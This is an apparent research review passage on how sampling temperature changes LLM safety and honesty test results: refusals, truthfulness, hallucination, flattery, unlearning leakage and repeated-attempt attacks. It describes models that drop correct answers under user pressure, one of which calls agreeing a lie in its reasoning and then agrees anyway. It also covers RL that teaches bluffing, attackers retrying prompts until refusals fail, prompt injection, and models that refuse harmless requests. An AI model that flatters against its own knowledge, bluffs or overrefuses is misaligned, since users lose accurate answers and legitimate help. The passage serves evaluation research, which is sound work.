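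The remaining failures come mainly from refusals that the list doesn't recognise. The software sent 715 of 8,512 greedy refusals to sampling. Most of the 715 began with a deflection, an objection to the request or an unlisted form of refusal, and only 31 began as if the model would help before declining. Sampling doesn't always turn a missed refusal into a failure. Qwen2.5-7B had the highest rate of missed refusals, at 20%, but about four-fifths of the resulting samples still refused.

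The method can't correct a harmful greedy answer. Llama-3.1-8B refused only 73.7% of the harmful WildJailbreak requests under greedy decoding and 75.7% with the check at T = 2. The small improvement came from requests that it answered under greedy decoding but happened to refuse when sampled. The method also preserves mistaken refusals. Gemma-4-E4B answered 76.6% of harmless JailbreakBench requests with ordinary sampling at T = 2 but 68.5% with the check, because the check repeated greedy refusals that sampling would sometimes have avoided.

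A developer who trusts the model's greedy decisions can therefore use high temperatures for varied text and lose few refusals. But the method treats greedy behaviour as the standard, so its quality is limited by the training that produced that behaviour.

### Comparisons with a model from before training

The closest before-and-after comparisons in these studies involve supervised training. Jiang and colleagues compared the 70B DeepSeek-R1-Distill with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which DeepSeek had fine-tuned on long reasoning to produce it. GPT-4o judged 350 pairs of answers on safety, preferring the original model's answer in 45.7% of them and the fine-tuned model's in 32.3%. The fine-tuning was meant to improve reasoning, but it apparently made the model somewhat less safe. The comparison did not vary the temperature.

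Chen and colleagues measured the effect of PreSafe at T = 0.6. For the 7-billion-parameter model, harmful compliance fell from 66.0% to 5.4% on StrongReject and from 64.4% to 18.8% on WildJailbreak. Their temperature sweep included only the trained models, so it doesn't show how much of this gain remains at higher temperatures.

Jiang and colleagues tested the untrained versions of the same two models, and these also became less safe as the temperature rose. So at least part of the decline that Chen and colleagues observed may have nothing to do with their training failing at high temperatures. The two groups used different judges and different measures of safety, so subtracting one set of results from the other would not be valid.

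## Honesty and factual accuracy across temperatures

A refusal usually appears in the first few words of an answer, while a false statement can appear anywhere. Researchers use "honesty" for at least four different qualities, and temperature may affect each one differently.

| Quality | Example of a failure | Tests at several temperatures |
|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | The model answers that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck | Several |
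| Admitting that it has no answer | The model recommends a hotel room when none meets the request | One model |
| Not misleading | The model's reasoning treats a claim as false, but its answer asserts it | None found |
| Not flattering the user | The model drops a correct answer because the user keeps objecting | Two small tests |

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) counts an answer as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so a model that replied "No comment" to all 817 questions would be perfectly truthful. The benchmark therefore also rates whether answers are informative. With a prompt that encouraged caution, GPT-3 was truthful on 58% of the questions but both truthful and informative on only 21%.

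### Why consistent answers can be consistently false

The TruthfulQA questions target popular misconceptions. Web text repeats some of these so often that a model may find the false answer more likely than the true one. Suppose a model has only two answers to the question about the mirror, and at T = 1 it gives the false one 70% of the time:

| | T = 2 | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
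| False answer | 60% | 70% | 84% | 100% |
| True answer | 40% | 30% | 16% | 0% |
| Two answers agree with each other | 52% | 58% | 74% | 100% |

When a model ranks a false answer above the true one, lowering the temperature makes it more consistent and less accurate. Raising the temperature improves accuracy a little and can also restore an overconfident model's calibration, as it did for the RLHF model described earlier. But it can never make the true answer more likely than the false one.

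If a model gives the true answer to one question 30% of the time and to another 70% of the time, lowering the temperature reduces its accuracy on the first by exactly as much as it raises its accuracy on the second. Its average accuracy over the two questions is therefore 50% at every temperature.

Temperature does not change which answer ranks first, but other methods can, such as training on correct answers, which Lin and colleagues did in *Steepest Paths First*.

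### Question answering close to greedy decoding

Lin, Hilton and Evans, who introduced TruthfulQA, also ran the first temperature test on it. Their main results used greedy decoding, and larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones. They found the same pattern when they sampled from GPT-3 at T = 1, whether they took a single answer or the most probable of 20. GPT-3 had not been trained with reinforcement learning, so the test does not measure whether gains from that training survive a change in temperature.

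*A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Sun, 2026) gives more precise figures for an instruction-tuned model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The study is mainly about more elaborate ways of making answers truthful, and it uses sampling at T = 0.3 as a simple baseline. The TruthfulQA score is the share of answers that a judge model, Llama-3.3-70B, rated both truthful and informative.

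| Benchmark | Questions | Greedy decoding | T = 0.3 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 61.1% | 62.1% | +1.0 points |
| HaluEval QA | 500 | 36.6% | 36.4% | −0.2 points |
| TriviaQA | 500 | 75.6% | 76.2% | +0.6 points |

The 95% interval for the TruthfulQA difference runs from −1.5 to +3.5 points, which rules out a large effect but not a modest improvement. The individual verdicts were less stable than the score. At T = 0.3 the model passed 61 questions that it had failed under greedy decoding and failed 53 that it had passed, so the verdict changed on 14% of the questions. Some of these changes may be noise from the judge, since 5.5% of its marks changed when Sun ran it again on stored answers.

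A temperature of 0.3 is also very close to greedy decoding. If two tokens have probabilities of 80% and 20% at T = 1, the more likely one has a probability of 99% at T = 0.3. The result is therefore weak evidence about sampling at T = 1, the default for many current models.

The combined score can also hide a shift from answering to not answering. On the first 100 questions, the share of truthful answers rose from 66% under greedy decoding to 73% at T = 0.3, but the share that were both truthful and informative rose only from 59% to 61%. Most of the extra truthful answers were therefore uninformative. This could be chance with so few questions, but it is a reason to report truthfulness and informativeness separately.

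The choice of judge affected the score far more than the temperature did. The same greedy answers scored 61.1% with Llama-3.3-70B, 50.6% with Qwen-235B and 39.4% with GPT-6 Astra. When the model revised its own answers, its score rose by 3.1 points with Llama as judge but fell by 3.9 with Astra. Only Llama judged the answers sampled at T = 0.3, so that one-point difference could also change sign with another judge. Prompting the model to reason before answering raised its score by 12 points on 200 questions, again with Llama as judge.

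### Invented content at higher temperatures

*HalluDial* (Luo, Shen and colleagues, 2024) found a clear effect of temperature on a different task. Each model received a short passage of facts and a conversation, and had to write the next reply. A reply counted as a hallucination if it contradicted the passage or made claims that the passage and conversation did not support. The hallucination rate stayed low and fairly stable at low temperatures, then rose sharply at higher ones.

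Errors that come from many very unlikely tokens would produce a curve of this shape, as in the earlier example of sampled summaries. If, at T = 1, 100 bad tokens equally share a probability of 0.1% at each step of a 35-token reply and one good token has the rest, the chance that the reply contains at least one bad token is 0.03% at T = 0.7, 3% at T = 1, 39% at T = 1.3 and 80% at T = 1.5. T = 0.3 is probably on the flat part of the curve, so Sun's result is compatible with this one.

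These errors differ from the misconception about the mirror. Lowering the temperature removes errors that come from rare tokens, but makes an error more frequent if it is already the most likely answer. Errors in HalluDial are more likely to come from rare tokens because the prompt contains the correct information. At T = 1, when the earlier conversation was accurate, GPT-4o hallucinated in only 2.8% of its replies and Llama-2-7B-chat in 10.9%.

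The size of the rise is less certain than its direction. Luo and colleagues counted hallucinations with HalluJudge, a 7-billion-parameter model they trained for the purpose. On ordinary replies from other models, HalluJudge's labels matched GPT-4's 79% of the time. A judge that never reported a hallucination would have matched them about 76% of the time, because most replies contained none. The ordinary replies in HalluJudge's training data were sampled at T = 1, so it may also have been less reliable on the stranger text that higher temperatures produce.

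### Requests with no valid answer

*First Things First* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models notice that a request is impossible. The model sees a list of essential and optional requirements and a screenshot from a shopping, booking or map service. In the "unanswerable" cases, nothing on the screen meets all the essential requirements, and the prompt tells the model to say so using a fixed sentence. The paper calls this a refusal, though it has nothing to do with harmful requests. It isn't quite an admission of ignorance either, because the screenshot contains all the information the model needs.

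They ran one model, Doubao-1.6-seed, at six temperatures:

| Accuracy | T = 0 | T = 0.2 | T = 0.4 | T = 0.6 | T = 0.8 | T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One valid answer | 78.7% | 88.2% | 79.4% | 81.1% | 90.2% | 89.5% |
| Several valid answers | 77.0% | 80.6% | 81.0% | 79.1% | 82.9% | 82.3% |
| Unanswerable | 84.1% | 73.6% | 62.3% | 61.4% | 77.6% | 77.8% |
| Overall | 80.6% | 81.7% | 72.2% | 71.9% | 82.7% | 82.4% |

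Ju and colleagues conclude that the tendency to refuse is stable because overall accuracy varies only moderately, but their results on unanswerable requests don't support this. Accuracy on those requests fell by almost 23 points between T = 0 and T = 0.6, then recovered most of the loss. Between T = 0 and T = 0.2, gains on other requests nearly offset a 10-point loss on unanswerable ones, so overall accuracy hardly changed. Results at T = 0.6 matched those at T = 0 for only 67% of unanswerable requests.

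Temperature alone is unlikely to explain the recovery. If a single choice determined whether the model handled a request correctly, raising the temperature would make it less reliable on the requests it handles correctly under greedy decoding, and would raise its success rate on the others to at most 50%. Those others made up 16% of the unanswerable requests, so they could account for at most 8 points of the 16-point rise measured between T = 0.6 and T = 0.8. Real answers involve many choices, so this is not a proof, but some other difference between the runs may well have contributed. Repeating the test several times at each temperature would show how much the results vary by chance.

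The same model also drafted the benchmark's requirements and acted as a judge in the study, although people checked the questions and answers. Ju and colleagues trained other models by reinforcement learning, with rollouts at T = 1, but did not include them in the temperature test. That training had little effect on the two Qwen models' accuracy on unanswerable requests, which rose by 1.6 points in the 3-billion-parameter model and fell by 1.6 points in the 7-billion-parameter one. The percentages fit a test set of 61 unanswerable requests, so each change would be a single request. The 7-billion-parameter model's overall accuracy rose by 16 points.

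### Flattery and deception

Two tests of flattery suggest that ordinary temperatures make little difference. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to play a mistaken user who keeps objecting for up to 25 turns. The tested model "collapses" if it asserts the user's false claim as its own unconditional view. On 100 questions that contained a false assumption, DeepSeek V4 Pro collapsed in 92% of conversations, and the rate stayed between 91% and 93% at the four temperatures tested.

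A collapse rate that close to 100% leaves little room for an increase and can hide a change in how quickly the model collapses. In the main experiment, DeepSeek V4 Pro had collapsed in 50% of conversations by turn 5 and 90% by turn 20. A temperature that made it take a quarter longer to collapse would therefore lower the final rate by only about two points. Comparing the rates at turn 5 would be a more sensitive test.

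*Beacon* (2025) asks models to choose between a well-reasoned answer and a more flattering one, and reports results for three models at T = 0.5, 1 and 2. Their choices were largely stable up to T = 1, but at T = 2 most of the models failed to follow the task. Any response other than the letter A or B counts as an error, so a lower score at T = 2 does not necessarily mean more flattery. The benchmark also tests how a model judges other people's answers, and a model that recognises flattery in those might still flatter in its own.

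We found no test of deception at several temperatures, but we could easily have missed one, because temperature checks tend to sit in appendices, as those by Ju and colleagues and Tang and colleagues do. The nearest evidence comes from Tang and colleagues, who analysed models whose reasoning they could read. In 50% to 89% of the collapses they analysed, depending on the model and type of question, the reasoning still contained the correct position. In one conversation about whether traffic lights detect cars by weight, DeepSeek V4 Pro described agreeing with the user as a lie in its reasoning, then agreed anyway. If a model reliably reasons its way to a concession like this, lowering the temperature would make the concession more consistent.

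### Whether training for honesty survives

None of these experiments compares a model before and after reinforcement learning at several temperatures, so they don't measure whether gains from training persist. They measure levels of honesty or accuracy, and in a few cases decisions.

Ordinary preference training may not make models more honest. In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) trained four models of up to 7 billion parameters on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, using supervised fine-tuning followed by either PPO or DPO. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA fell by an average of 25%, mostly during the supervised step. Agreement with stereotyped statements rose from under 40% to over 80%, which Li and colleagues think may be because the models learned to agree with users. Both tests used beam search without random sampling, so the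 results describe only the models' most probable answers, and sampling might show a smaller or larger decline in accuracy.

*TruthRL* (2025) describes training models specifically to be truthful, using reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers and gives a neutral reward of 0 for admitting ignorance. When the reward for admitting ignorance was −0.5, the model invented more answers, and when it was +0.5, the model abstained too often. There appears to be no published temperature sweep of a model trained by reinforcement learning for truthfulness or abstention, so it is not yet known whether the trained balance between answering and abstaining holds at other temperatures.

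The theory suggests that lowering the temperature could shift the balance between saying "I don't know" and guessing in either direction, for the same reason as with stock refusals. Lower temperatures should favour a stock "I don't know" when the model's wrong guesses start with many different words. They should favour guessing when most answers are guesses that share an opening such as "It was", or when one wrong guess is especially likely, as it might be with a popular misconception.

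Temperature could also affect whether a model learns honesty at all. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) examines when reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards teaches a model to bluff on logic problems. Suppose an honest attempt earns r with probability p, the model's success rate before training, and a bluff always earns b. The two then have the same expected reward when r/b equals 1/p, and honesty tended to survive when r/b was above about that threshold. Sharpening the model raised p from 0.66 to 0.77 on one set of problems, which lowers the predicted threshold from 1.52 to 1.30. If sampling rollouts at a lower temperature also raised the success rate, it might make honesty easier to preserve during training. However, it would also produce less varied answers to compare during training.

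## Failures that a single greedy answer does not show

Many safety tests check one greedy answer per prompt. That is enough to predict how a service that uses greedy decoding will respond to those prompts, but a service that samples can fail on prompts the model refuses under greedy decoding.

Suppose a model makes a single choice to help or refuse on each of 100 harmful prompts. Before training, it helps 5% of the time on 80 of the prompts and 60% of the time on the other 20. Training lowers the 60% to 40% and changes nothing else.

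| How often the model helps | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 20% | 0% | 20 points |
| One sample at T = 1 | 16% | 12% | 4 points |
| At least once in ten samples | 52.1% | 52.0% | 0.1 points |

Training lowers the sampled rate at which the model helps on the 20 weaker prompts from 60% to 40%. Greedy decoding always picks the more likely option, so the model helps on all 20 before training and none afterwards, and the greedy failure rate across all 100 prompts falls from 20% to 0%. With sampling, the other 80 prompts fail 5% of the time, so the overall failure rate falls only from 16% to 12%. A greedy test therefore overstates the sampled failure rate before training, understates it afterwards, and makes the gain look five times as large as it is for a customer who samples.

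Training that lowers the chance of success per attempt from 60% to 40% makes little difference to someone who can ask ten times, because they will almost certainly succeed at least once either way.

### How failures add up over repeated attempts

If a prompt fails with probability p each time, and the answers are independent, the chance of at least one failure in k attempts is

$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

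With p = 0.01 and k = 100, this is about 63%. The formula applies to one prompt at a time. Using the trained model's average rate of 12% gives 72% for ten attempts, but the correct figure is the 52% in the table. The 72% is too high because retries add little on the 20 prompts that already fail often.

The judge's mistakes add up in the same way. If a judge wrongly marks 1% of safe answers as harmful, then with 100 samples per prompt, a model that never fails will appear to fail at least once on 63% of prompts.

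A short run of safe answers is also weak evidence that p is low. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn, 2024) uses a standard statistical bound to put an upper limit on p. After S failures in n samples, the limit at confidence 1 − α is the (1 − α) quantile of a beta distribution with parameters S + 1 and n − S. With no failures, this simplifies to 1 − α^(1/n). At 95% confidence, the limit is 63% after three safe answers, 26% after ten, 3% after 100 and 0.3% after 1,024. Larsen's recommended minimum of three samples per prompt therefore can't rule out frequent failures.

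### Knowledge that reappears under sampling

Some of the clearest evidence against relying on greedy tests comes from unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model, such as private data or copyrighted text. Scholten and colleagues tested a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. Its greedy answers suggested that the training had worked. When they sampled, the upper limit on the leak rate was above 10% for 38% of the questions. (The observed rates were lower than these limits, and any answer containing the right keyword counted as a leak.)

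They also used TOFU, a set of questions about invented authors. For two unlearning methods, average leakage under sampling was about the same as under greedy decoding, but it varied considerably between samples. A greedy test can therefore get the average right and still miss the occasional answer that leaks the information.

*Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) measures how leakage grows with the number of attempts. Its metric is the expected score of the most revealing answer among k samples. If each answer either leaks or doesn't, the metric equals the formula above, averaged over questions. The researchers draw 200 answers per question and average over all possible groups of k, which gives a steadier estimate than drawing k answers once.

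The table shows some of their results on TOFU for a 1-billion-parameter model sampled at temperature 1 with no top-p cut-off. A second model judged whether each answer implied the true one. NPO and BLUR-NPO are unlearning methods, and the last row shows a model trained without the data to be forgotten.

| Questions with a leak | 1 sample | 8 samples | 128 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 28.8% | 63.5% | 88.6% |
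| After NPO | 20.6% | 47.6% | 74.5% |
| After BLUR-NPO | 10.9% | 30.7% | 55.2% |
| Never trained on the data | 16.9% | 38.0% | 62.2% |

If every question had leaked at NPO's average rate of 20.6%, 84% of them would have leaked at least once in eight samples. Only 47.6% did, so some questions leak often and others rarely or never.

In the last row, a model that never saw the data still appears to leak on 62% of questions in 128 attempts, presumably through lucky guesses and errors by the judging model. NPO is only 12 points above this baseline, and BLUR-NPO is below it throughout. Much of the apparent leakage on this benchmark therefore isn't evidence of remaining knowledge, although Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that almost all existing methods fail to make models forget. In one of their examples from a set of news questions, the model that had not seen the article also gave the right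 number for a new bus route within 64 samples.

These experiments do include the model from before unlearning, so they can measure a gain. NPO lowers leakage by 8 points with one sample and by 14 points with 128 samples. Its gain survives repeated sampling, although leakage becomes very high.

Top-p affected leakage more than temperature did. With a top-p of 0.2, leakage stayed nearly flat as the number of samples grew, even at T = 1, whereas without a top-p cut-off it rose even at T = 0.2. A top-p of 0.2 leaves only the top token whenever that token has a probability of at least 20%, so decoding is nearly greedy whatever the temperature. Test results published with the temperature but not the top-p therefore omit an important setting.

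### Whether unlearning is a fair model for refusal

Unlearning and refusal training both suppress answers that a model could otherwise give, and an early token can determine whether the suppressed answer appears. Reisizadeh and colleagues show that once sampling happens to pick the first token of a supposedly forgotten fact, the model completes the rest with high confidence. Similarly, a compliant opening can lead to a harmful answer.

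Unlearning and reinforcement learning are less alike in how they usually train the model. Most unlearning methods use a fixed set of stored texts, so they don't train on the leaks that sampling would produce, whereas reinforcement learning can penalise harmful answers that the model samples. DPO is closer to unlearning because it also uses stored text, and NPO, an unlearning method, is in effect DPO with only the rejected answers.

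An experiment by Reisizadeh and colleagues suggests that this difference matters. Their method, RULE, samples answers during unlearning, picks out those that leak and trains against them. Adding it to GradDiff, an existing method, cut leakage over 128 samples from 83.5% to 4.1%. A model never trained on the data scored 62.2%, so RULE evidently taught the model to avoid the true answers, which is closer to refusal than to forgetting. If training on sampled failures helps refusal as much, results from ordinary unlearning overstate how often models trained by reinforcement learning fail under sampling. But a model that already refuses most harmful requests produces few failures to train on.

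A leaked fact may also be a single name, which a model can guess in 128 attempts more easily than a long set of working instructions. Unlearning results are therefore good evidence that greedy tests can miss failures, but their leak rates are a poor estimate of how often a model will stop refusing.

### Repeated tests of harmful requests

Scholten and colleagues also tested refusal directly, using the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench and three models of up to 7 billion parameters. A classifier scored each answer for toxicity. For all three models, the average score was higher under sampling than under greedy decoding. They did not test versions from before alignment training, so the result does not show whether sampling changes the gain from that training.

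The direction of that difference varies. It reverses with training in the example at the start of this section, and the models Larsen tested complied less often at T = 1 than at lower temperatures.

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) adapts a method engineers use to make electronic parts fail sooner. The test sends the same prompts to a model many times, at several temperatures, and estimates a failure rate per answer. On the first set of prompts, Gemma 3N E4B failed 5.5% of the time at T = 0, 6.8% at T = 0.7 and 7.6% at T = 1.

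The main experiment used 90 prompts from 18 risk categories and collected 100 answers per prompt at T = 0, 50 at T = 0.5 and 20 at T = 0.8. The failure rates of GPT-4o, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B changed little across these temperatures, but GPT-OSS-20B's fell from about 8% at T = 0 to about 3% at T = 0.8.

Broadwater counted gibberish as a failure, so GPT-OSS-20B's better score at the higher temperature does not necessarily mean that it refused more reliably. At T = 0, 6.1% of its answers were gibberish and 1.7% were harmful or failed to refuse. At least three points of the five-point improvement must therefore come from a drop in gibberish. As with the other models in this experiment, there was no version from before reinforcement learning to compare GPT-OSS-20B with.

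The definition of failure also affects comparisons between models. Broadwater multiplies failure rates by the number of requests to estimate how many incidents a service should expect:

| Expected incidents per 100,000 such requests, T = 0 | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 5,361 | 1,262 |
| Harmful answers and other failures to refuse | 19,504 | 1,715 |
| The same, plus gibberish | 19,504 | 7,821 |

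Gemma has 2.5 to 11 times as many incidents, depending on the definition. These numbers are for requests like those in the test. If only one request in 1,000 were of that kind, Gemma would give about five harmful answers per 100,000 requests.

For every model, fewer prompts were free of failures when Broadwater took repeated samples than in a standard test with three answers at T = 0. This is expected when answers vary. A prompt that fails 1% of the time passes a three-answer test 97% of the time but a 100-answer test only 37% of the time. If greedy decoding always gave the same answer, however, 100 answers at T = 0 would reveal no more than the first.

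### Why temperature 0 is not fully repeatable

Greedy decoding is deterministic in theory, but token scores can differ slightly between runs because computers round numbers as they add them, which makes the result depend on the order of addition. For example, with three significant digits, adding 0.004 to 1.00 twice gives 1.00, because each sum is rounded down. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and adding that to 1.00 gives 1.01 after rounding.

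Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) traces most of the variation to batching. A server processes several users' requests together, in batches whose size depends on how busy the server is. The batch size can change the order in which the GPU adds numbers. The same request sent twice can therefore get two different greedy answers, although the server would repeat its results exactly if it received the same set of requests.

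Thinking Machines, an AI company, asked a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model about Richard Feynman 1,000 times at T = 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". All 1,000 were identical throughout when the company used software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. In a speed test on a smaller model, the fastest version of that software took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26.

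*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and version of the GPUs, as well as batch size, change answers. Reasoning models are especially sensitive because a small difference in an early token can change all the reasoning that follows.

Rounding can only change a greedy choice when the top two tokens are almost tied. A model that assigns 99% probability to a refusal opening will pick it on any server, but one that assigns it 50.01%, against 49.99% for the alternative, may not. Changed refusals should therefore be rare and occur mostly on borderline prompts.

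*A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026), an ICML workshop paper, compared greedy answers to the same prompts under different batch conditions. In the first study, on three models of 1 to 3 billion parameters, the automatically assigned label changed on 0.51% of safety tests and 0.14% of ordinary capability tests. Kadadekar then read 63 of the changed cases. Only 17 were real changes in behaviour, and most of the rest were reworded refusals that the scoring software had mislabelled. The corrected rate is about 0.16%, though it depends on one person's judgement.

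A larger study of 15 models, which did not apply a similar correction, found rates from 0% to 2.39%. Safety labels changed about as often as capability labels. Labels changed from compliance to refusal 159 times and in the other direction 81 times, so batching did not generally make the models less safe. The type of alignment training had no detectable relation to the rate, although 15 models are too few to rule one out. The best predictor of the rate was how often a model's text changed at all.

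Kadadekar also re-ran 55 cases in which the label had changed. The label changed again in 22 of them on standard software and in none on software whose results do not depend on batch size. These rates are far below the differences between sampled answers in the refusal experiments described earlier, so a greedy answer is close to repeatable for most purposes. Some of these changes would still occur in a service that handles millions of borderline requests.

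### Choosing a test for each kind of service

| Service | Answers to collect | Result to report |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | One answer to each of many prompts from the deployed software under normal load, with some repeats | Share of prompts that fail, and share whose outcome changes |
| Sampling, with one attempt per user | One or a few answers to each of many prompts, at the deployed temperature and top-p | Average failure rate |
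| Sampling, with retries | Many answers to each prompt, at the same settings | Chance of at least one failure in k attempts, averaged over prompts |

To estimate an average failure rate, testing 1,000 prompts with one answer each is usually better than testing 100 prompts with ten answers each, because answers to the same prompt tend to be alike. Measuring the risk from retries instead requires many answers to each prompt. To show with 95% confidence that a particular prompt fails less than 1% of the time, a tester needs 299 answers to that prompt without a failure.

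Users of a greedy service can't gain much by repeating a request, but they can reword it. Each wording may get a different answer, so a test for that service should include several wordings of the same request. Refusal-gated decoding needs tests with both reworded and repeated requests, because it returns some greedy refusals and samples the other answers.

If customers can change the temperature or top-p, the developer has to test the range of settings they can choose. When comparing the model with its version from before reinforcement learning, the developer also has to give both the same number of attempts, as the example at the start of this section shows.

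### What developers' 2026 safety reports disclose

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports how often the model responded harmlessly to single harmful requests in seven languages. The rate was 94.67% through the API without a system prompt, with a margin of 0.73 points, and 99.53% on Claude.ai. Its account of these results doesn't give the temperature or the number of answers per prompt, and it refers to an earlier system card for most of the method. Outside developers can't change Fable 5.1's temperature, so the missing number of answers matters more to them.

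Anthropic ran 61 malicious requests to its coding agent ten times each, and the model refused 90.3% of the time. A model that always complied with about six of the requests and never with the others would produce that average, and retrying would not help an attacker. The average would be about the same if the model complied with every request one time in ten, but then an attacker who tried any request ten times would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic could distinguish these cases without further testing by reporting how many of the 61 requests the model complied with at least once.

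Anthropic does report results for repeated attempts at prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. The chance that an attacker succeeds against Fable 5.1 is 0.1% with one attempt, 0.7% with ten and 1.0% with 15. These figures include some requests that Anthropic's safeguards passed to an older model. There were five successes in 7,124 runs, or 0.07%, and applying the repeated-attempts formula to that rate gives the reported figures for ten and 15 attempts.

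xAI's *Grok 4.20 model card* (2026) describes the kind of training that matters most here. xAI first fine-tuned the model on examples of reasoning about its refusal policy, then used reinforcement learning on harmful and harmless requests to improve its decisions about which to refuse. Its refusal test uses single requests in several languages, with a separate model as judge. Running the copy from just before the reinforcement learning through the same test, with several answers per prompt, would measure how much that step improved refusal under sampling.
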